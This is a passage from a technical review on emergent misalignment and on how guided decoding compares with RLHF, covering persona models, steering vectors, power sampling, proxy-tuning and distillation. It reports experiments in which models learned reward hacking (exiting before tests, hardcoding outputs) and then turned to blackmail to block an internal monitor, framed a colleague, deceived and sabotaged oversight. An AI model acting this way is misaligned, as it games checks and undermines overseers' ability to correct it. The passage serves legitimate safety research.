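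Developers would not deliberately reward bad advice, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the best-controlled public test of the effects. It uses Llama-3.3-70B to replicate a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The model trained on 103 coding problems whose tests were incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. For comparison, Jose and Stastny trained other models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times.

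They then scored the models on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. In the ninth test, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that monitors its internals. In the tenth, it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law, which would lead its firm to expand the AI trading program.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs, and misalignment rose at about the time cheating began. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the training instructions said that cheating counted as aligned behavior, models still cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. This result is less certain than the main one, because another replication,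 by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

Learning to cheat doesn't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### A toy model with two personas

A *persona*, in this context, is a character whose way of writing a language model can imitate. Suppose that a base model has only two. The careful persona has a probability of 0.9, writes insecure code 10% of the time and gives harmful advice 1% of the time. The careless persona has a probability of 0.1, writes insecure code 90% of the time and gives harmful advice 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

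Now treat two examples of insecure code as evidence about which persona is writing. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the careless persona is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^2}{0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.081}{0.090} = 0.9$$

The rate of harmful advice rose from $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 6\%$ to $0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 45\%$, although neither example contained any advice.

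A guided decoder can match the trained model's 82% rate of insecure code. The shared optimum has that rate if insecure code has a reward of 1, secure code has a reward of 0 and $\beta$ is about 0.33. But when someone asks for advice, there is no code to reward, so all the candidates have the same score and the decoder returns the base model's distribution unchanged.

| System | Probability of careless persona | Insecure code | Harmful advice |
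|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 18% | 6% |
| Training that shifts the personas | 0.9 | 82% | 45% |
| Training that changes only coding | 0.1 | 82% | 6% |
| Guided decoder | 0.1 | 82% | 6% |

In the third row's network, the careful persona has learned to write insecure code about 81% of the time, and nothing else has changed. Both trained networks match the shared optimum exactly on coding prompts, so they score equally on the training objective. The gap between the second row and the decoder is therefore a difference in kind.

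Real training seems to favor broad misbehavior over narrow misbehavior. According to Puri and Prakash, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a model can learn narrow misbehavior alone if a KL penalty discourages wider changes. Without such a penalty, the broad solution fits the training data better for a weight change of the same size.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that reinforcement learning can act on personas in this way. In their theory, a model is a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only the weight $w_i$ of each. The weights come from adjustable numbers $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ and the mixture earns $\bar r$, gradient ascent on the reward gives

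$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Policies that earn more than the average reward gain weight, until only those with the highest reward remain. In the toy model, rewarding insecure code without a KL penalty would eventually leave only the careless persona, and the rate of harmful advice would rise to 50%.

They also built such a mixture in a real network, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to respond as either Alice, who answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, or Bob, who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then made the model respond as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labeled B. Best-of-N with the same reward for correct answers should have raised accuracy under both labels, because Bob's correct answers would still have been among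 the candidates. But the researchers built the two characters into the network deliberately, so the experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, not that it explains emergent misalignment.

### What a decoder can still spread

Under the formula for $\pi^*$, if the scores of all responses to an unrelated prompt lie within $\delta$ of one another, an exact decoder changes no response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ loosens this bound, and with best-of-N even a tiny difference in score can decide which response the decoder returns. Such differences would make advice more harmful only if harmful answers tended to score higher.

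Harm could also spread within a single conversation, because the frozen model reads everything written so far, including the insecure code that the decoder selected. In the toy model, two insecure programs earlier in a conversation raise the careless persona's probability to 0.9, just as two training examples do. A later request for advice would then get a harmful answer 45% of the time. Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. Unlike the effect of training, this effect disappears when a new conversation starts.

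The reward model is a more serious route, because it is also a trained network. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a leading open reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. They tested it on 799 pairs from eight subjects, seven of which were absent from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, it never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards it did so in 87.6% of pairs when trained on medicine and 97.6% when trained on finance. A control model, trained to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher, scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs.

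The change was hard to notice with ordinary tests, because the models' overall scores on a standard reward model benchmark fell by only about five points. It was also limited, since on pairs of answers to Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, the models preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

A decoder using such a reward model could spread harm widely. After medical training, harmful answers scored 2.6 points above sound ones on average. If a harmful answer had a base probability of 6% and this advantage over the alternative, the shared optimum at $\beta = 1$ would return it about 47% of the time. Guided decoding could be riskier than RLHF here. If developers used the reward model for RLHF on coding prompts alone, its high scores for harmful medical answers would never enter training directly, whereas a decoder would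 apply them to every health question.

This remains a prediction, because Puri and Prakash did not use their reward models to train or guide a language model. No published study seems to have run best-of-N with one of the narrow rewards that caused emergent misalignment in training, either. A good first test would use Wang and colleagues' graders in best-of-N to select inaccurate answers from the original o3-mini until it gave them as often as the trained model did. Both systems could then answer the same 44 unrelated prompts. Until then, the claim that guided decoding avoids emergent misalignment rests on the mathematics and on how the reward model scores unrelated answers.

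### Whether RLHF amounts to conditioning

In the toy model, training is evidence about who is writing. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a general version of this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A pretrained model predicts text, and a prompt conditions its predictions on earlier text. Under their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, RLHF similarly adds a condition, for instance that the writer is helpful, and the finished model still predicts text. If the hypothesis is false, RLHF may instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

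Their main theoretical reason to believe it is the Bayesian reading of KL-penalized RLHF, though they also raise two objections. First, a pretrained model has to predict all kinds of writers, including ones who pursue goals, but RLHF requires it to produce only one. Training might therefore keep the machinery for pursuing goals and discard the rest of what the model uses for prediction. Second, a prompt states its condition outright, whereas an RLHF model has to store the condition in its weights. If the condition is complicated, training may more easily find an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself what earns reward.

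The blog post *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* objects that RLHF trains a model to steer text toward high scores and removes variety, while conditioning tries to preserve the original distribution. This fairly describes much RLHF in practice, but it applies less to the shared optimum, which preserves variety among equally rewarded responses.

"Conditioning" can mean two things here. In the Bayesian reading, the model conditions on the response being acceptable, separately for each prompt, which is what an exact guided decoder does. In the persona account, the model conditions on a fact about the writer, which then affects its responses to every prompt. If training produced only the first kind of conditioning, rewarding bad car advice would not change answers about money. The emergent misalignment experiments fit the second kind much better.

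The second kind also specifies the condition less precisely, because different conditions can fit the same rewards. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and an AI that pretends to be helpful. The two might behave alike on every training prompt but very differently elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for the persona account in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active in the misaligned models also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

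Still, training doesn't behave exactly like an update on evidence. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behavior. The models then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. If they had really accepted this view, learning to cheat should have been only weak evidence of bad character. Instead they became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55, while models that had not seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Perhaps the documents changed what the models said without changing the association between cheating and bad character. Documents did shape later behavior when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the models didn't already have.

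Marks and colleagues broadly favor the persona account but think equating fine-tuning with conditioning is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user's message describes a coin flip that will decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete this message, it chose the side leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. In similar tests, its pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. If training had changed only the assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected how the model completed a coin flip in the user's message.

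*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that narrow training also damages the mechanisms a model uses to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. The toy model can't represent such damage because it only reweights a fixed set of personas.

### The same effect in a frozen model

A model can show emergent misalignment without any change to its weights. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran it and the original on the same 6,000 coding requests. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each layer to get a *steering vector*. They then multiplied this vector by 3 and added it to the activations of the original, frozen model while it read a prompt and began its answer.

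The table shows how often each system gave a coherent, harmful answer on two benchmarks of harmful requests, for three of the six models tested.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | HEx-PHI | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | StrongREJECT | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
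| Qwen2.5-32B | HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models. Steering Qwen3.5-27B with vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice also raised its rate of harmful answers. Control vectors that Cao and colleagues extracted from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. This control matters because other researchers have found that even random vectors can weaken a model's refusals.

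The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because a strength of 3 triples the measured difference. At a strength of 1, only 0.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers were harmful. The rate rose to 37% at 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where nearly all the output was incoherent. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since at a strength of 3 these tests give 12.8% and the main comparison gives 23.3%. The benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues' original finding concerned malicious answers to ordinary questions. Models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harm.

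Even so, the result traces much of the effect to internal directions that coding shares with other subjects. Pushing the activations along such a direction affects many kinds of answer, whether the push comes from new weights or from a vector added to a frozen network. Cao and colleagues took their vectors from a fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning isn't essential. They cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan, who optimized a vector directly to make a model write vulnerable code and found that it also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. So freezing the weights alone doesn't keep an intervention narrow. Guided decoding stays narrow because it acts on the outputs, one prompt at a time, and only where the reward model scores them differently.

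### When the spread is useful

Developers usually want good behavior to extend to prompts they didn't train on. Training the toy model on two examples of secure code instead lowers the careless persona's probability from 0.1 to about 0.001 and harmful advice from 6% to 1%. A decoder that rewards secure code leaves harmful advice at 6%. To reduce it, the decoder would need a reward model that also penalizes harmful advice.

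Wang and colleagues found that narrow training can also improve a model's behavior more broadly. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers about health. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.5% of its answers on the misalignment test were misaligned. Fine-tuning on secure code instead reduced the rate to 0.1% in the same number of steps. The model trained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code, so the health training seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment more than the insecure coding.

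Examples of good behavior can also help before alignment training begins. Marks and colleagues describe work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. The assistant later built from that model behaved better, and adding descriptions of malicious AI systems made it behave worse.

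## Reproducing a trained model's gains while sampling from the base model

Training can change a model's behavior on prompts that the training never covered, whereas guided decoding changes only the responses that its reward model scores differently. This raises the question of how much of a trained model's behavior a system could reproduce without changing the base model's weights.

Whether decoding-time alignment differs in kind from trained alignment depends on what the decoder uses besides the base model. Some decoders use only the base model's probabilities, while others also use a trained model's predictions. The base model stays frozen in both cases, but a decoder that uses a trained model still depends on trained weights, and its output can reflect whatever that model learned in training.

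Much of the recent evidence comes from math problems, where a program can check the final answer. For these problems, developers usually replace the reward model with a reward for correct answers and train with GRPO.

### Sharpening the base model's own distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely solutions even likelier. If that is right, sampling from a sharper version of the base distribution should have a similar effect. They use the *power distribution*,

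$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the base model. With $\alpha = 4$, the value that worked best, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

The power distribution is a special case of the shared optimum $\pi^*$, with the base model's log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$, because $p^\alpha = p \, e^{(\alpha - 1)\log p}$. That reward contains no information about correctness or human preferences, so sharpening helps only if the base model already gives better responses higher probabilities. In the earlier example, where the vague, decent and excellent answers had base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, power sampling at $\alpha = 4$ would return the vague answer 98% of the time.

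Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same ending. Another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two endings equally often, so each of its responses has a probability of 0.3. At $\alpha = 4$, the power distribution gives the first response, which is the most probable, 61%. Sampling at the matching temperature of 1/4 gives it only 16%, because it picks the opening without accounting for how the second one's probability is later split between two endings.

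*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that power sampling is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with each token's weight multiplied by one extra factor, $\sum_z p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})^\alpha$, where $z$ ranges over the possible completions. In the example, this factor is 1 for the first opening and $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$ for the second. It plays the same role as the value function in an exact guided decoder and is just as hard to compute.

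Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two drafts at a time. The base model writes a draft $y$. The algorithm picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new draft $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current draft is $y$. The first fraction favors drafts that are more probable under the base model, and the second corrects for the rewriting step proposing some drafts more often than others. After enough rounds the drafts follow the power distribution, though for long texts "enough" can be an enormous number. To speed this up, Karan and Du build the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rounds of rewriting per block. On MATH-500,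 a set of 500 competition problems, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved 74.8% of MATH-500, compared with 49.6% for ordinary sampling and 78.5% for a model trained with GRPO on similar problems. Power sampling came close to the GRPO model without further training or an answer checker. But sampling at low temperature alone solved 69.0%, so a standard decoding setting accounts for most of the improvement.

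Samplers faster than Metropolis–Hastings get about the same accuracy. Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor from sampled continuations. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) drops and duplicates parallel candidates, as Agentic Monte Carlo does. In that paper's comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, all three samplers solved between 70.6% and 71.5% of MATH-500. Metropolis–Hastings took 28 times as long as ordinary decoding, and Power-SMC 1.6 times as long. Since three quite different approximations score so similarly, a more exact sampler would probably not improve accuracy much on these problems.

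### Power sampling on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit when it repeated the MATH-500 test with three other models and its own GRPO runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Study | Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature or greedy | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
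| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Karan and Du | Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

In the 2025 results, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models, but in the 2026 results it recovers only 18% to 27%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. For ordinary sampling, Karan and Du used a temperature of 1.0, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6, which already sharpens the model somewhat. The later GRPO runs also improved more on greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat GRPO mainly because GRPO had hardly improved the model.

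The benefit disappeared on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used all 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME, an American high school competition. Their figures for Qwen3-4B average 10.9% for power sampling, 11.7% for greedy decoding and 19.3% for the GRPO model. With Qwen3-8B, power sampling did worse than greedy decoding on both years they tested.

The reward is one likely reason, because a base model that gets nine problems in ten wrong often gives its highest probabilities to wrong solutions, and sharpening makes those more common. The sampler may also have failed to reach its target distribution. Responses could run to 8,192 tokens, but each block still got only ten rounds of rewriting. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the target or the sampling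 was at fault, so it shows a limit of the method as currently run, not of every decoder that uses only the base model.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then ran the GRPO model alongside the base model on the same text. At each step, if the two models' most probable next tokens agree, the decoder samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the GRPO model's top token.

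The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Replacing only those tokens raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain across the three pairs of models.

One problem shows how a single token can matter. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The solutions fall into two families, with 51 and 67 members. In one response, the decoder had added these to get 118, and the base model's top token would have started a new section heading. The GRPO model's top token was "Wait", and the response went on, mostly in the base model's words, to check whether the families overlap. They share the pair (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117. The base model alone failed in all 16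 attempts, while the combined decoder succeeded in 10.

To find out which replacements matter, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler changes. The GRPO model nearly always begins with "Alright", so they forced the base model to begin that way and then let it generate the rest without intervention.

| System | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
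| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set places | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The GRPO model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| GRPO model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain, presumably by steering the base model toward text in which people work through problems carefully, although finding that word required looking at the trained model. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Most were ordinary changes of wording, and imitating the conspicuous ones with a fixed rule hurt performance. For example, the GRPO model writes "Wait" almost six times per response, but a fixed rule also inserts it where the reasoning was going well.

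The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its predictions most. A classifier given only the base model's probabilities and the token's position ranked a heavily changed position above another position about 97% of the time. Choosing which token to write there is harder, and in this experiment the information needed to choose it came from the trained weights.

With 256 attempts per problem, the combined decoder solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the GRPO model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the GRPO model is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model comes close. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the benefit comes from combining them within a response. GRPO had made the model's responses much more alike, while the decoder kept some of the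 base model's variety. The decoder ran both models at every token, so the comparison holds the number of attempts equal but not the computation.

### Few changed tokens, but a large change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had earlier found similar sparsity in ordinary alignment. It compared the next-token probabilities of base models with those of their aligned versions, and at most positions the two had the same top token. The researchers took this as support for the idea that alignment tuning is superficial, and they showed that a fixed prompt called URIAL could close much of the gap without any tuning.

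Changing a small number of tokens can still change the distribution a lot. Zhang and colleagues' decoder replaced about 250 tokens per response. None of the replacements was the base model's most likely token, so each had a base probability of at most one half, and forcing it adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the KL divergence from the base model. The total is at least about 170 nats per response, and best-of-N would need more than $10^{70}$ samples to reach it.

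So these results don't show that selecting among the base model's complete responses could match training. Each borrowed token affects the rest of the response. The combined decoder's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the GRPO model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

### Adding the difference between two models

The idea of combining a base model with a trained one while generating goes back several years. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, wanted to know what a large model would do after fine-tuning that only a small model had received. Let $p_L$ be the large base model, $p_S$ the small one and $\pi_S$ the small one after fine-tuning. Their method, *emulated fine-tuning*, aims at

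$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p_L(y \mid x) \, \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the exponential of an implicit reward, which measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered each response's probability. If the small model has reached its shared optimum, the fraction equals $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. The formula then gives the large model's shared optimum for the same reward and $\beta$ without fine-tuning the large model.

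To generate text, the decoder applies the formula to each token. A network first produces a raw score for every token, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the decoder samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\ell_L + \ell_S^{\text{tuned}} - \ell_S^{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ stands for each model's logits and softmax is the step that turns them into probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula under the name *proxy-tuning*.

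When the two base models are the same, their logits cancel and the decoder reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly on every prompt. When they differ, rescaling at each token introduces an error, because the small pair of models reflects how promising each token is if the small base model writes the rest. The result is exact for the large model only if having it write the rest instead would change every candidate token's value by the same amount. For example, suppose a small model usually fails at proofs by induction and has learned not to start them. The formula would make a large model less likely to start such a proof, even if it could have finished it.

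The exact case has no practical use, since one could run the fine-tuned model instead, but it clarifies what a difference in kind could be. The decoder keeps the base weights frozen and still generalizes exactly as the trained model does. If fine-tuning on insecure code had made $\pi_S$ give malicious advice, the decoder would give it too. So when guided decoding behaves differently from RLHF on unfamiliar prompts, frozen weights alone can't explain the difference. It also matters whether the decoder uses a reward model that scores each new response or a model that has already learned from the training prompts how to respond.

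Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the same arithmetic to change how strongly a model is aligned. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the shared optimum at one value of $\beta$, then the optimum at $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda} \, \pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

The decoder approximates this by sampling each token from $\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda \, \ell^{\text{aligned}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \ell^{\text{base}})$. In the three-answer example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives the answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Setting $\lambda = 2$ changes these to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which is exactly the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$.

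The identity is exact for whole responses at any $\lambda$, provided the trained model is at its optimum. The token-by-token version is generally exact only at $\lambda = 0$, where it returns the base model, and at $\lambda = 1$, where it returns the aligned model. At other values it is only approximate because, like low-temperature sampling, it rescales the probabilities after every token instead of once per response.

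The approximation worked well in practice. On summarization of Reddit posts, the researchers trained one model at $\beta = 0.1$ and used it to imitate models at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. The imitations had win rates similar to those of models actually trained at those values, even when $\lambda$ was well above 1. Very large values of $\lambda$ caused problems in other tests. At $\lambda = 10$, a chat model still refused to explain how to make a fake credit card, but its text was becoming incoherent.

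### From mathematics to preferences and safety

Power sampling by itself does little for safety. Sharpening favors whatever the base model already does most, which may be to comply with harmful requests. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, lowering the temperature hardly changed how often the base model answered the DataAdvisor requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du found that power sampling scored 8.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 7.6% for a GRPO model trained only on mathematics. This doesn't show whether power sampling can match a model trained on preferences.

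Prompts can supply some of the missing information about preferences. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuned model in the logit formula with a small model given an extra instruction, such as to be an emotional assistant. The resulting change in the logits acts as a reward. They used 50 examples of one person's choices to fit weights for a set of these rewards, and then predicted that person's other choices correctly about 70% of the time.

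Decoders that use a trained model have much stronger results. In the main proxy-tuning experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. Meta had trained the chat models with demonstrations and RLHF.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base, proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on everyday instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
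| Toxic responses to hateful prompts | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the large base and chat models. It came close to the large chat model on following instructions, matched it on toxicity and beat it on truthful and informative answers, all tests on which the small chat model was already good. On arithmetic it recovered only about half of the gain. The toxicity result shows that the small chat model's low toxicity survives the transfer, but not that the large base model contributed to it, since the small chat model was never toxic either.

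*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends proxy-tuning to models that split text into tokens differently. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from another family gave better results than the Llama base model or the small tuned model.

Decoding can also adjust a balance between goals that training would set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their implicit rewards during generation. Changing the proportions of the mix moved responses smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness, and using a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the whole range of trade-offs.

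A decoder can even get higher rewards than the trained model it uses. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) picks, from the tokens that are plausible under a DPO model, the one whose probability DPO raised most. On HH-RLHF, the resulting responses beat the DPO model's greedy responses in 60% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, the judge was another reward model, and pushing further in the direction of training risks overoptimization.

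Sparse token replacement is harder to apply outside mathematics. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer. For open-ended requests, a reward model would have to pick the best response, and it would make mistakes. Varied responses can also be a liability for safety, because even one harmful response in 256 may be unacceptable.

The replacement rule could also miss dangerous tokens. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so replacing a handful of tokens might be enough if the rule picked the right ones. Suppose the base model starts a refusal 70% of the time and a harmful answer 30% of the time, and training has cut the harmful start to 0.1%. Both models have the same top token, so Zhang and colleagues' decoder would sample from the base model and, at their temperature of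 0.6, still begin the harmful answer about 20% of the time. Adding the full difference in logits would reduce this to 0.1% at a temperature of 1, because that formula also transfers changes in tokens that were never the most likely choice.

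## Training a model to imitate its own guided decoding

Developers can train a model to imitate a guided decoder through *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher*. Here the teacher is the guided decoder, and the student starts as the decoder's base model. Because the two share a base model, a reward model and a set of training prompts, comparing them shows which of the decoder's properties remain when its behavior is trained into the weights.

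### Forward and backward imitation

The simplest recipe is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers run best-of-N on each training prompt and fine-tune the base model on the winning responses. If $\pi_D$ is the decoder's distribution and $\pi_\theta$ the student's, this minimizes the *forward* KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\log \pi_D(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

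Only the second term depends on the student's weights, so minimizing the divergence means raising the average log-probability that the student assigns to the decoder's outputs. Training therefore requires samples from the decoder, but not the probabilities the decoder assigns to them.

The *backward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_D)$, uses responses sampled from the student instead of the decoder. Minimizing it discourages responses that the decoder would rarely return. This requires the decoder's probability for each response, at least up to a constant factor.

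If the decoder samples exactly from the shared optimum $\pi^*$, backward distillation is RLHF, because maximizing the KL-regularized objective minimizes the backward divergence from $\pi^*$. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-based post-training in these terms. On this view, RLHF distills an ideal decoder that would take too much computation to run.

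Both divergences are zero only when the student and decoder agree, so the direction matters only if the student does not match the decoder exactly. Suppose the decoder splits its probability almost evenly between two good answers, and training can produce only the two students in the table.

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
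| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student, which still gives both good answers but gives the bad one 30% of the time. Backward KL is lower for the second, which avoids the bad answer but almost never gives answer B.

### Best-of-N in a single sample

Backward distillation of best-of-N needs a formula for its output distribution. Let $P_{<}(y)$ be the probability that one response from the base model scores lower than $y$, and $P_{\le}(y)$ the probability that it scores no higher. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns $y$ exactly when all N draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself:

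$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) = P_{\le}(y)^N - P_{<}(y)^N$$

When each individual response is very improbable, this is close to $N \, p(y \mid x) \, P_{<}(y)^{N-1}$. Substituting that into the backward KL and dropping constants leaves an objective to maximize:

$$(N-1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log P_{<}(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p)$$

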